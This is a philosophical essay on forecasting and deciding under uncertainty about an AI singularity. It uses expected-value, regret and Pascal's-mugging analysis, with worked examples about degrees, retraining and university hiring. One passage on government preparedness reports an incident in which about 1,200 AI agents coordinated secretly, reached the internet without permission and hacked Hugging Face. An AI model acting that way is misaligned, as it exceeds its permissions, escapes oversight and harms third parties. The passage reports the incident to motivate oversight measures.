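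Roache's best example is a child trapped in a cave. Most people would send rescuers even if the child had probably died. King and colleagues respond that if several children are trapped in different caves and there aren't enough rescuers, it makes sense to start where success is most likely. But their version puts one child in each cave. Suppose one cave holds a single child with a 50 percent chance of rescue, and another holds thirty with a 10 percent chance of getting them all out. Many people would send the rescuers to the thirty despite the lower odds, which is Roache's point.

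So her argument works against a rule that would confine ethics to present or imminent problems. King and colleagues concede this, and instead prefer current issues unless a future one is serious enough to outweigh them. But her argument gives no way to tell which of the countless unlikely futures deserve the effort. It also doesn't justify the foreshortened conditional, because someone who prepares for a severe outcome with a probability of 0.02 still has to state that probability.

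### Exploring a future without forecasting it

The philosopher Armin Grunwald agrees with Nordmann that much writing about nanotechnology was speculative, but thinks critics misclassified it. He accepts speculation about future technology as long as writers make clear what kind of knowledge it rests on. Such speculation belongs to what he calls explorative philosophy, which examines what visions of the future mean and what they assume about human beings, but speculation never counts as applied ethics. An opinion piece from the Oxford Martin School offers a similar rule of thumb. The more of a technology's features writers have to guess, the more they should stick to theoretical conclusions and avoid practical recommendations.

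This division works well for much of the debate about meaning and work. Lederman can explore a world where labour isn't needed because he isn't advising anyone to quit their job. *Dirty Hands, Speculative Minds, and Smart Machines* adds that speculation can bring out values and questions that people would otherwise miss. But the rule doesn't help a student who has to choose a degree this year. Any choice she makes assumes something about the future, and declining to forecast only leaves that assumption unstated.

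Lucivero, Swierstra and Boenink (2011), in *Assessing Expectations*, suggest how to examine such a bet. They agree with Nordmann and Rip that ethicists should check promises, but object that a "reality check" covers only whether the technology would work. A promise also includes claims about how people will use the technology and why it is desirable. Their example is a chip that would let men test their fertility at home. Its engineers had reasons to sound confident in public, so Lucivero and colleagues recommend visiting the laboratory, where the doubts are easier to see. Whether the chip is usable depends on things like how many times a man has to repeat the test and what his doctor does with the result. People may also disagree about what would make it good, since engineers might care about accuracy, doctors about control over the result, and patients about portability.

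Lucivero and colleagues think that claims about desirability usually aren't speculative enough, because they assume that morality will stay the same. Technology can change it. The contraceptive pill, for example, weakened one of the main arguments against homosexuality by separating sex from procreation. A forecast that AI tutors will replace lecturers therefore needs more than evidence that the tutors can teach and that nineteen-year-olds will keep studying without a timetable. It also needs some thought about whether people in 2045 will still believe that education should come from a person. Nordmann's worry that we can't judge the future from the present applies as much to relying on today's values as to predicting what future minds will be like.

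In later work, Nordmann extended his criticism to anticipation in general. He argued that thinking too hard about plausible futures may make us worse at seeing what is happening now, and that it creates an illusion of control. In *Responsibility through Anticipation?*, Urueña (2022) answers that this criticism applies to only one of four ways to use a picture of the future. For example, a university could predict how many history students it will have in 2040. It could set a target for 2040 and work backwards, or compare several futures without choosing one. Or it could study the forecasts themselves and ask who made them, on what assumptions, and who benefits if people believe them.

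Urueña finds that Nordmann's objections apply mainly to making predictions and don't apply to studying the forecasts themselves, which Nordmann recommends. Studying them is useful for understanding interviews in which AI executives predict a revival of the humanities. But a university that understands why Anthropic makes such predictions still needs at least a rough estimate of how likely they are to come true to decide how many historians to hire.

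### What has changed since 2007

When Nordmann wrote, the popular case for a singularity relied heavily on long-run graphs like Kurzweil's. He said such graphs had no standing among academic historians of technology. *Against nanoethics*, a blog post about a meeting with him, reports that he wanted a committee of historians and statisticians to assess Kurzweil's thesis about exponential growth.

Researchers have since done much of the checking he asked for, though they have mostly studied AI research rather than technology as a whole. They have estimated the returns to research effort, and METR has found that the pace of progress at one leading company nearly doubled. We can now assess the "if" as people assessed global warming, by looking at present conditions. On that evidence, a singularity-type event before 2050 is a realistic possibility but not a safe assumption. Bostrom's modest request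 in 2006 also looks more reasonable than Nordmann allowed, although "nobody has ruled it out" is still a weak argument.

The evidence about what would follow a singularity has improved much less. Nobody has seen an economy after a singularity, so claims about its wages come from models and claims about its universities come mostly from argument. A reader impressed by METR's measurements may also accept a prediction about the end of scholarship, which METR didn't study. The idea that a singularity will happen was incredible in 2007 but now has some support, so careless arguments more often fail at the step from a singularity to its consequences.

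### An argument about universities, with its probabilities

Here is a foreshortened argument of a familiar kind:

> AI is about to surpass every human scholar. When it does, universities won't need historians, so they should stop hiring them for permanent posts now.

The argument starts with a singularity that might happen, then treats it as one that will. It also combines an event in AI research with a change in the whole economy, and moves from what universities will need one day to what they should do today. One could repair the argument by considering a single permanent post that a university would fill in 2027 and asking whether the university will still need it in 2050.

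| Claim | Probability | Where the number comes from |
|---|---|---|
| A singularity-type event happens before 2050 | 0.4 | Middle of the range of 0.2 to 0.6 |
| It transforms the whole economy before 2050, given that it happens | 0.6 | Within the range of 0.5 to 0.75 |
| The university no longer needs the post, given both | 0.7 | Invented |
| The university no longer needs the post, given no economy-wide singularity | 0.25 | Invented |

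The first two numbers multiply to 0.24, the probability of an economy-wide singularity before 2050. The probability that the university stops needing the post is then 0.24 × 0.7 + 0.76 × 0.25, or about 0.36. The rewritten argument runs like this:

> The probability of an economy-wide singularity before 2050 is about 0.24. If it happens, the probability that this post becomes unnecessary is 0.7. If it doesn't, the probability that the post becomes unnecessary for other reasons is 0.25. The overall probability that the post becomes unnecessary is therefore about 0.36.

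Slightly more than half of the 0.36 comes from futures with no economy-wide singularity, in which falling enrolment or slower automation ends the need for the post. As in the earlier example of humanities posts, the total changes less than the probability of a singularity does. Raising the probability of an economy-wide singularity from 0.1 to 0.45 raises the total from 0.30 to 0.45. Changing the 0.25 estimate for futures without such a singularity affects the total more than an equal change to the 0.24 probability of one, because the 0.25 applies in about three quarters of cases.

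The forecast alone doesn't settle whether the university should hire. A post that becomes unnecessary in 2045 would still provide eighteen years of teaching. The university also needs to estimate what it would lose if it left the post empty and no singularity came. Separating these questions from the forecast at least lets two people who disagree about the conclusion find out which estimate they disagree about.

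### Concluding something from an unpredictable event

The 0.7 in that table might seem unjustified, because Vinge said that our models fail at the singularity. If that is literally true, nobody can estimate what universities would need afterwards.

Someone who knows nothing about that number can still put limits on the forecast, because a probability has to lie between 0 and 1. With the other numbers unchanged, the probability that the university stops needing the post ranges from 0.19 (if a singularity would certainly preserve the post) to 0.43 (if a singularity would certainly end it). Someone who gave an economy-wide singularity a probability of 0.9 would get a range from about 0.03 to 0.93, which is almost no information. An unpredictable event therefore weakens a forecast only in proportion to the event's probability. Someone who is sure that the singularity is coming, and that nobody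 can see past it, has no grounds for a confident opinion about anything after it.

Someone who says the singularity is unpredictable also can't claim that it will be wonderful or terrible. Some people confidently predict one or the other anyway, but they have to give up either that prediction or the claim that the singularity is unpredictable.

Hardly anything is unpredictable in every respect. In Yudkowsky's chess example, a weak player can't predict the moves of a much stronger one, because anyone who could would be equally strong. But the weak player can predict losing. Similarly, we might not know how a superintelligence would design a power station but still be fairly sure that the station would need fuel or sunlight. We could also be fairly sure that a letter nobody has scanned would still be in its box in Hull.

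A singularity-type event, measurably defined as years of advance happening in months or less, would probably make many predictions worse, but the definition doesn't imply that prediction fails. The effect has to be judged separately for each conclusion. For example, the conclusion that people will have less time to retrain follows almost directly from the definition, while the conclusion that people will prefer human novelists depends on tastes that could change too.

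### Why a detailed future is more convincing

People often judge a specific story more probable than a general event that includes it. In 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman tested this on professional forecasters at a conference. They asked one group how likely it was that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983, and another group how likely it was that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and such a suspension would follow. The second group's estimates were about three times as high on average, even though the combination can't be more probable than the suspension alone, which could also happen without an invasion. Tversky and Kahneman called this mistake the *conjunction fallacy*. The invasion supplied a cause, which made the suspension easier to imagine.

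A scenario about AI consists largely of such causes. "Half of all history departments close by 2040" may sound alarmist. It sounds more reasonable if we add that a new model appears in 2031, students start to prefer it as a tutor, and a state legislature notices the savings, but each added event makes the whole story less probable.

Scenarios are still useful. *AI 2027* lays out events in sequence, which makes it easier to find a step to dispute than if it gave only a date. A scenario can also give readers good reason to think its ending more likely if it shows them a route they hadn't thought of, but its vividness alone is not a good reason. One way to tell the difference is for readers to estimate the probability of the ending before reading the scenario, and afterwards to name the fact or mechanism that justifies any change.

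### Hanson's conditional forecast

In *The Age of Em* (2016), the economist Robin Hanson works out what would follow if engineers learned to scan a human brain and run a copy of it on a computer before anyone built human-level AI in another way. He calls such a copy an em, short for emulation. In his scenario, companies can copy their best workers cheaply, so em wages fall to about the cost of running an em. Many ems think much faster than people, and they crowd into a few dense cities to communicate quickly. The economy doubles every month or so, and the era may last only a year or two.

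Hanson defends studying the future by observing that far more scholars study the past, although only the future can still be influenced. He applies standard results from economics, physics and other fields to one unusual assumption. Because ems are copies of people, much of what social scientists know about people should apply to them. He tries to describe what would happen if no one made a special effort to change it, whether or not he would like the result. He expects the analysis to be useful in at least 30 percent of future situations if his main assumptions hold, and in at least 10 percent overall.

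The two percentages make the "if" explicit, so Hanson avoids the mistake that Nordmann criticised. He also partly avoids the problem of minds that we can't imagine, because an em starts with a human mind. That makes the scenario easier to analyse, but it doesn't make it probable. The book contains hundreds of linked claims, and the probability that all of them are right must be tiny. Hanson asks only that enough of them be useful, which seems the right standard for such a book.

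Since 2016 the most capable AI has come from models trained on large amounts of text and other data, and nobody has emulated a human brain. The book's "if" therefore looks much less probable than it did when the book came out. This doesn't refute the book's claims about what would follow from it, though we may never be able to test them.

Some of the book's conclusions can still be useful because they need only part of the "if" to be true. Wages fall among ems because employers can copy a worker cheaply, and employers could do the same with any AI that did that work. Korinek and Suh reach a similar result without assuming brain scans. Hanson's claims about how ems would make friends or form clans depend on ems having human minds, so they lose their support if ems never arrive. Readers can check whether each conclusion depends on scanned brains or only on workers that can be copied cheaply.

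## How much weight to give the singularity in a decision

A possible future's weight in a decision is its probability multiplied by the difference the choice makes in that future. Someone deciding whether to study accounting or history, who gives an economy-wide singularity before 2050 a probability of 0.24, must therefore also estimate how much better one choice would turn out than the other, with a singularity and without one. An improbable future can outweigh a probable one if the choice makes a large enough difference in it, and even a nearly certain future has no weight if the choice makes no difference in it.

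### The break-even probability

Suppose somebody can either prepare for a singularity or carry on as usual. Let p be the probability of a singularity, d_S the gain from having prepared if it comes, and d_N the loss from having prepared if it doesn't. The average gain from preparing is

p × d_S − (1 − p) × d_N.

This is above zero, which makes preparing the better choice, if

p > d_N / (d_N + d_S).

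The right-hand side is the *break-even probability*, at which the two choices are equally good. It is 0.5 if the possible gain and loss are the same size, and 0.1 if the gain is nine times the loss. A writer who foreshortens a conditional, in Nordmann's sense, sets p to 1 without saying so, which removes the possible loss from the calculation.

Suppose a student is choosing between a vocational degree in accounting and a humanities degree, and we score each on an invented scale that combines pay, security and enjoyment. Without a singularity, the accounting degree is better by 4. With one, the humanities degree is better by 2, because neither degree leads to much pay and the humanities graduate gets more out of studying. The break-even probability of a singularity is therefore 4/(4 + 2), or 2/3. At a probability of 0.3, accounting is better by an expected 0.7 × 4 − 0.3 × 2 = 2.2. The range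 given earlier for an economy-wide singularity before 2050 goes up to only 0.45, which is below break-even, so accounting is the better choice for anyone who accepts that range and these values.

If the choice of degree makes no difference after a singularity, d_S is zero and the break-even probability is 1. The student should then choose the degree that is better without a singularity, even at p = 0.9. A high p still makes the choice matter less. At 0.9, accounting is better by only 0.4 on average, so the student shouldn't pay much extra in fees for it.

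Timing matters too, because any advantage gained before a singularity still counts. Suppose the student graduates in 2030 and accounting's advantage of 4 builds up evenly over a 40-year career. If the singularity arrives in 2048, the accountant is already 1.8 ahead. If the humanities graduate gains 2 after that, d_S is only 0.2, and the break-even probability rises to about 0.95.

### Dividing up "no singularity"

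The student's first calculation treated every outcome except a singularity as a single future. Dividing that future into a plateau and gradual automation changes the answer.

| Future | Probability | Advantage of the humanities degree | Probability × advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plateau | 0.2 | −4 | −0.8 |
| Gradual automation | 0.5 | +1 | +0.5 |
| Singularity | 0.3 | +2 | +0.6 |
| Total | 1 | | +0.3 |

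The humanities degree now comes out slightly ahead. The probability of a singularity is the same, but the estimate of how the student would do without one has changed. The first calculation subtracted 4 points from the humanities degree in every future without a singularity, but that figure fits only a plateau, in which accountants keep their jobs. Under gradual automation, AI takes over most of an accountant's tasks partway through the career, and the student thinks the humanities degree would be better by 1 point. The average loss without a singularity is then about 0.4 points instead of 4.

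Dividing a future into scenarios does not by itself change the total. If the future's true average were −4 and gradual automation were worth +1, a plateau would have to be worth −16.5, and the total would still be −2.2. The mistake is easy to make because people asked to imagine the world without a singularity tend to imagine the present.

If the probabilities of a plateau and of gradual automation stay in the same proportion to each other, the break-even probability of a singularity falls from 0.67 to 0.18. That is within the range of 0.1 to 0.45, so people who disagree about the singularity may now also disagree about which degree to choose. But the student's choice is even more sensitive to the probability of a plateau. With the probability of a singularity still at 0.3, raising the probability of a plateau from 0.2 to just over 0.26, and lowering that of gradual automation to match, makes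 accounting the better choice again.

### Rules for choosing

All these calculations maximise *expected value*, the sum of each outcome's value times its probability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) describes the closely related expected utility theory as the prevailing theory of how to choose means to one's ends. It also lists four problems that have led philosophers to propose rival theories: infinite or unbounded value, goods that people can't compare, imprecise probabilities, and aversion to risk.

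The student already faces some of these. The single scale requires comparing a salary with an understanding of the French Revolution, and nobody has a good way to do that. The +0.3 is also only an average, and the student will actually get −4, +1 or +2. A student who chooses a degree only once and has no savings could reasonably refuse a one-in-five chance of the −4. Expected value can allow for some of this. If that outcome would hurt a poor student as much as −6, the total falls to −0.1 and accounting becomes the better choice.

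Some people who work on AI policy give extra weight to futures in which they would have the most influence. An expected-value calculation already includes part of this extra weight. Suppose a researcher's project would do ten times as much good if a singularity came soon, which has a probability of 0.1. The weights are 0.1 × 10 = 1 for a singularity and 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 for everything else, so the less probable future deserves slightly more of the researcher's attention. A researcher who also acts as if the probability were higher than 0.1 counts the influence twice.

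A student's choice of degree won't affect whether a singularity happens, but a government's regulations might, so the government needs a separate estimate of p for each option. Tadepalli suggests that a government that wants to slow AI could prioritize slowing gains in efficiency over slowing gains in capability, because efficiency is closer to the threshold for an explosion in his model.

A more cautious approach is to look for choices that do fairly well in every future. *What to Do If You Take AGI Seriously* (2026), a forum essay written with help from Anthropic's Claude, applies a version of this by requiring that advice be worth taking even if nothing transformative happens for fifteen years. This test works well for cheap precautions, such as building up savings, but it is too strict for anything expensive, since nobody would buy fire insurance if it had to be worth the money in years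 without a fire.

A more formal version uses regret, the gap between what someone gets and the best they could have got in the future that actually happens. The rule is to choose the option whose largest possible regret is smallest. Suppose the student could also take a mixed degree, with accounting as the main subject and some history. Values are again measured relative to accounting.

| Degree | Plateau | Gradual automation | Singularity | Expected value | Largest regret |
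|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accounting | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Humanities | −4 | +1 | +2 | +0.3 | 4 |
| Mixed | −1 | +0.3 | +0.5 | +0.1 | 1.5 |

The humanities degree has the highest expected value, while the mixed degree has the smallest worst-case regret. Many people would find the mixed degree sensible. But the rule of minimizing worst-case regret ignores probability, so the recommendation would be the same even if a plateau had one chance in a million.

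Adding an option that the student would reject can also change the choice under minimax regret. Suppose the student could instead drop out and start an AI company, worth −10 in a plateau, 0 under gradual automation and +6 in a singularity. The company's largest regret is 10, the highest of any option, so the student rejects it. But having it available raises the largest regret of the mixed degree to 5.5 and that of accounting to 6, while the humanities degree stays at 4. Under this rule, the student should now switch from the mixed degree to the humanities degree.

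Imprecise probabilities call for a different kind of caution. If the student can only narrow p to between 0.1 and 0.45, the humanities degree could score anywhere from −0.19 to +0.66. One rule is to stick with the default unless the alternative is better throughout the range. Two students with the same values and evidence would then choose differently if one had been planning to study accounting and the other history. It is hard to see why an earlier plan should count for so much, though the rule does at least show that the forecast hasn't settled the choice.

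For ordinary choices, it still seems best to start by calculating expected value over a range of probabilities that reflects the real uncertainty. If the same degree comes out ahead at both ends of the range, the student doesn't need a more precise probability. If not, the student can reasonably choose the less risky degree.

### When the probability is tiny

Maximising expected value can lead to strange decisions when a tiny probability is multiplied by an enormous prize. In Bostrom's (2009) *Pascal's mugging*, an unarmed mugger asks Blaise Pascal for his wallet, which holds 10 livres, worth one happy day to Pascal. In return, the mugger promises to use magic to give him an extra 1,000 quadrillion happy days. Pascal thinks there is one chance in 10 quadrillion that the man will keep his promise. The expected gain is therefore 100 happy days, against a loss of one, and Pascal, who is committed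 to maximising expected value, hands over the wallet. Every quantity in the story is finite, so the paradoxes of infinity can't explain the result.

Bradley Monton argues in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility* that we should treat very small probabilities as zero, whatever is at stake. This requires a threshold, and the philosopher Petra Kosonen reviews the proposals in *Longtermism and Tiny Probabilities*. The eighteenth-century naturalist Buffon proposed one in 10,000, the chance that a man of 56 would die on a given day, because reasonable people ignored that risk. His contemporary Condorcet proposed one in 144,768 for similar reasons. Monton suggests one in 2 quadrillion, though he thinks people may reasonably differ. Even his threshold is high enough that Pascal would refuse to hand the mugger his wallet.

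One defence of such rounding, made in Rethink Priorities' *An Epistemic Defense of Rounding Down*, is that evidence usually doesn't fix definite probabilities for very improbable events. Pascal has no evidence that would distinguish a probability of one in 10 quadrillion from one in a million quadrillion, and the deal is bad at the lower probability.

Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, objects, however, that a person who ignores small probabilities will act differently depending on how the world is described. For example, a 0.24 probability of a singularity before 2050, spread evenly over the hours until then, gives each hour about one chance in 840,000. That is below both eighteenth-century thresholds, so a person who considered each hour separately could ignore the singularity altogether. Dividing the future into hours would not change a decision based on expected value.

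In his paper *In defence of fanaticism*, the philosopher Hayden Wilkinson accepts what Monton wants to avoid. *Fanaticism* is the view that for any guaranteed good and any probability above zero, some prize is large enough that a gamble on it at that probability is better than the guaranteed good. His example is a donor with $2,000 who can either save one person from malaria for certain or fund research into computing with an exotic form of matter. The research has a tiny chance, perhaps one in 10¹⁰⁰, of allowing infinitely many blissful lives. Wilkinson admits his own intuition is against the research, but he thinks intuitions about small probabilities are poor evidence. He cites a finding that jurors were as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence when the rate of false matches was 1 percent as when it was one in a million.

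Wilkinson's simplest argument starts with a trade most people would accept, a slightly lower chance of winning for a far bigger prize, say 1 percent less chance for ten times as much. If every such trade is an improvement, a long enough series of them leads from a certainty to a gamble that almost always fails. About 3,700 trades are enough to reach Pascal's one in 10 quadrillion. To resist the conclusion, someone has to refuse a trade that looks just like the others, or deny that a series of improvements adds up to an improvement. He also argues that people who reject fanaticism must let their choices depend on distant events they can't affect, including events in ancient Egypt.

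Beckstead and Thomas argue in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* that any theory must have at least one of three uncomfortable features: it sometimes requires gambling everything on a tiny chance, it sometimes requires passing up an enormous gain to avoid a tiny risk, or it violates the principle that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C.

We don't have to settle this question to think about current forecasts. Even 0.1, the bottom of the range for an economy-wide singularity before 2050, is a thousand times Buffon's threshold. In *In Defence of Moderation*, Barrett compares decision theories to classical mechanics, which works well for objects of moderate size and speed but breaks down at the extremes. A probability between 0.1 and 0.45 is well inside the moderate range.

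The dispute does matter for anyone who counts all of humanity's future as part of the stakes. If preparing means giving up 4 units of value and would gain a million in a singularity, the break-even probability is four in a million, so the forecast hardly matters. But very few choices by one person would make a difference of that size. The relevant probability is the small chance that a particular act changes the outcome. In *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, the philosopher Dylan Balfour replaces the mugger's magic with realistic estimates of the tiny chance that an everyday act affects humanity's future.

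Kosonen thinks such tiny chances are the strongest reason to doubt that people should devote themselves to the far future, but she still rejects that reason. She imagines an asteroid that many defence systems could try to stop, each with a tiny chance of hitting it. If there are 10,000 systems and each has a one in 20,000 chance, every operator could cite Buffon as a reason to stay at home, although together they have about a 39 percent chance of saving the world. So a tiny individual chance doesn't justify doing nothing when many people can act together, though it is a reason to check whether they really are acting together. The student's degree doesn't raise this problem, since it will almost certainly affect the student.

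### Learning before choosing

So far the student has had to choose at once. Often the student can wait, and waiting is worth something if the student might learn a fact that changes the choice. In the first version of the example, with a break-even of 2/3, evidence that doubled p from 0.3 to 0.6 wouldn't help the student choose, because accounting would still be better.

In the version with three futures, it would help the student more to know whether AI will level off than whether a singularity is coming. Choosing now gives an expected value of 0.3. Knowing for certain whether a singularity was coming, and choosing accounting if it wasn't, would raise that to 0.6. Knowing for certain whether AI was going to level off would raise it to 1.1, because the humanities degree is better in both the other futures.

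Nobody can know for certain whether AI progress will plateau, but weaker evidence can still help. Suppose that progress during the next year has a 70 percent chance of looking stalled if a plateau is coming, and a 10 percent chance otherwise. A student who waits a year, then chooses accounting if progress looks stalled and the humanities if it doesn't, has an expected payoff of 0.75. That is 0.45 more than the expected payoff of choosing now, so waiting makes sense if the student loses less than 0.45 by delaying a year.

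Tadepalli calculated how much of the uncertainty about an intelligence explosion would disappear, on average, if he knew one of the inputs to his model exactly. Knowing the rate at which AI gets more efficient would remove 45 percent of the uncertainty, and knowing all five other inputs together would remove 24 percent. The remaining 31 percent comes from the way efficiency combines with the other inputs, so it would disappear only if both were known. Knowing only the growth of task lengths, the most widely discussed of these measurements, would remove almost none of the uncertainty.

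These percentages apply only inside the model, which leaves out computing power for experiments, so learning the efficiency rate would settle less in reality. The result is still useful for deciding what to measure. Existing estimates of efficiency progress disagree widely, and the companies that run the most advanced models could presumably improve on them quickly by publishing their own data.

The value of a fact also depends on who is deciding. The efficiency rate could change what a government does about AI research, but it would be of little use to the student, who would learn more by finding out whether local firms still hire junior accountants.

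### Plans that wait for evidence

A government can't delay all its preparations until it knows more, because legal and physical safeguards can take years to set up. Chan and colleagues therefore propose that governments prepare measures in advance and activate them as evidence emerges.

Preparing to act can be worthwhile even if acting immediately isn't. Suppose, as an invented example, that emergency action costs 20 and prevents damage of 100 if a singularity comes. If p is the probability of a singularity, acting now is worthwhile only if p is above 0.2. At p = 0.1, it loses 10 on average. Now suppose the government can spend 1 on a plan that lets it act in time if it gets a warning. The warning comes in 80 percent of cases with a singularity, and as a false alarm in 10 percent of cases without one. At p = 0.1, the plan is worth 0.1 × 0.8 × 80 − 0.9 × 0.1 × 20 − 1 = 3.6 on average. It is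 worthwhile if p is above about 0.05.

Most of the plan's value comes from the warning. If the government can't see inside the companies and gets a warning in only 40 percent of singularities, the value falls from 3.6 to 0.4. This supports Chan and colleagues' first priority, finding out what is happening in AI research. Companies use their most advanced systems internally first, and existing rules either don't adequately cover that use or don't specify what companies must report.

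Chan and colleagues want governments to consider requiring AI companies to submit standard reports to government and outside auditors. Figures on how companies divide research spending between people, experiments and running AI researchers would improve estimates of the returns to research effort. Figures on the share of research contributions that come from AI, and on the speed of efficiency gains, would help detect the start of an intelligence explosion. Companies would also report incidents involving their internal systems. Auditors might work inside some companies, as Nuclear Regulatory Commission inspectors do at American power stations.

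Governments would also hold more drastic measures ready, including conditions for continuing development, limits on how much capabilities can rise in a given period, and ways to pause particular research workloads in data centres. Some tests would have to run on isolated networks. Chan and colleagues point to an incident in which about 1,200 of OpenAI's agents, which were supposed to work separately on a cybersecurity test, coordinated through a makeshift message board, got onto the internet without permission and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. They also recommend emergency plans for sudden job losses, international instability and a loss of control over AI, with war games to practise for an intelligence explosion.

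Such powers can also do harm. Chan and colleagues warn that a government might use badly written rules to slow every company except a favoured one, and that delay postpones benefits such as new medical treatments. Countries also have to worry about rivals that don't slow down, so the proposals include research on how to verify international agreements.

Setting the thresholds is harder than listing the measures. If a government lowers the threshold to get a warning in 95 percent of singularities, but also gets false alarms in 30 percent of other cases, the plan in the example is worth only 1.2. If it waits to be sure, it may run out of time. In Li and colleagues' model, a government that needed a year might have to start before full automation. Agreeing on a threshold beforehand also makes it harder for a company that has crossed it to argue that its own case is special.

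### A student, a worker and a university

The student can do on a small scale what Chan and colleagues recommend to governments. A university that lets students choose their main subject after a year offers much of the benefit of waiting without a year off. Before starting, the student could write down what would justify switching, such as fewer than half of last year's accounting graduates having found a job in accounting. Otherwise the student may be tempted to treat whatever happens as confirmation of what they already believed.

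*What to Do If You Take AGI Seriously* goes further and recommends shorter qualifications, so that people can change direction without starting again. This makes sense for skills that go out of date quickly. But flexibility has drawbacks whether or not the singularity happens. Three short courses may impress an employer less than one degree, and learning Greek or surgery takes years of commitment.

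Suppose a 45-year-old bookkeeper could retrain as an electrician. In invented units, retraining costs 3 and is worth 9 if it rescues the bookkeeper from unemployment. If the probability of an economy-wide singularity is 0.24, and the bookkeeping job disappears with a probability of 0.8 if one happens and 0.3 if it doesn't, the overall probability of losing the job is 0.42. That seems to justify retraining, because its expected value is 0.42 × 9 − 3, or about +0.8. But if machines would also be doing electrical work after a singularity, retraining helps only if there isn't one, and its expected value falls to 0.76 × 0.3 × 9 − 3, or about −0.9.

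So the bookkeeper would do better to keep the job and start with something cheaper, such as taking a first evening course and asking about apprenticeships. If the firm stops replacing bookkeepers who leave, the probability of losing the job without a singularity might rise to 0.5, and full retraining would then be worth about +0.4. Savings are useful whether the job disappears slowly or suddenly, and could be especially useful in a singularity that left most income with the owners of capital.

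The university from the previous section is considering a permanent post in history from 2027, with a 0.36 probability that it won't need the post in 2050. Suppose the post costs 1 unit a year and provides teaching and research worth 1.3 units a year for as long as the university needs it. If the university needs the post for all 23 years, hiring gains 6.9 units. If the need ends after 12 years and the university has to keep paying, hiring loses 7.4. Leaving the post empty is therefore better only if the probability that the need ends is above 6.9/(6.9 + 7.4), or 0.48. The university's estimate never rose above 0.45, even at the top of the range for an economy-wide singularity. On these figures, it should hire the historian, and committee members who disagree about the singularity can still vote the same way.

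A five-year contract would let the university wait for more evidence, but the historian would carry the risk, and the best candidates might go elsewhere. Closing the whole department is much harder to reverse than leaving a post empty for a year, because the university loses the people who could teach the subject, choose new colleagues and tell a good thesis from a bad one. It should want stronger evidence before doing that, and the evidence should be about its own students. The university could agree to review the department if enrolment stays below a set number for three years. This rule would respond to falling demand from any cause, including AI, and the committee would not have to guess the date of a singularity.
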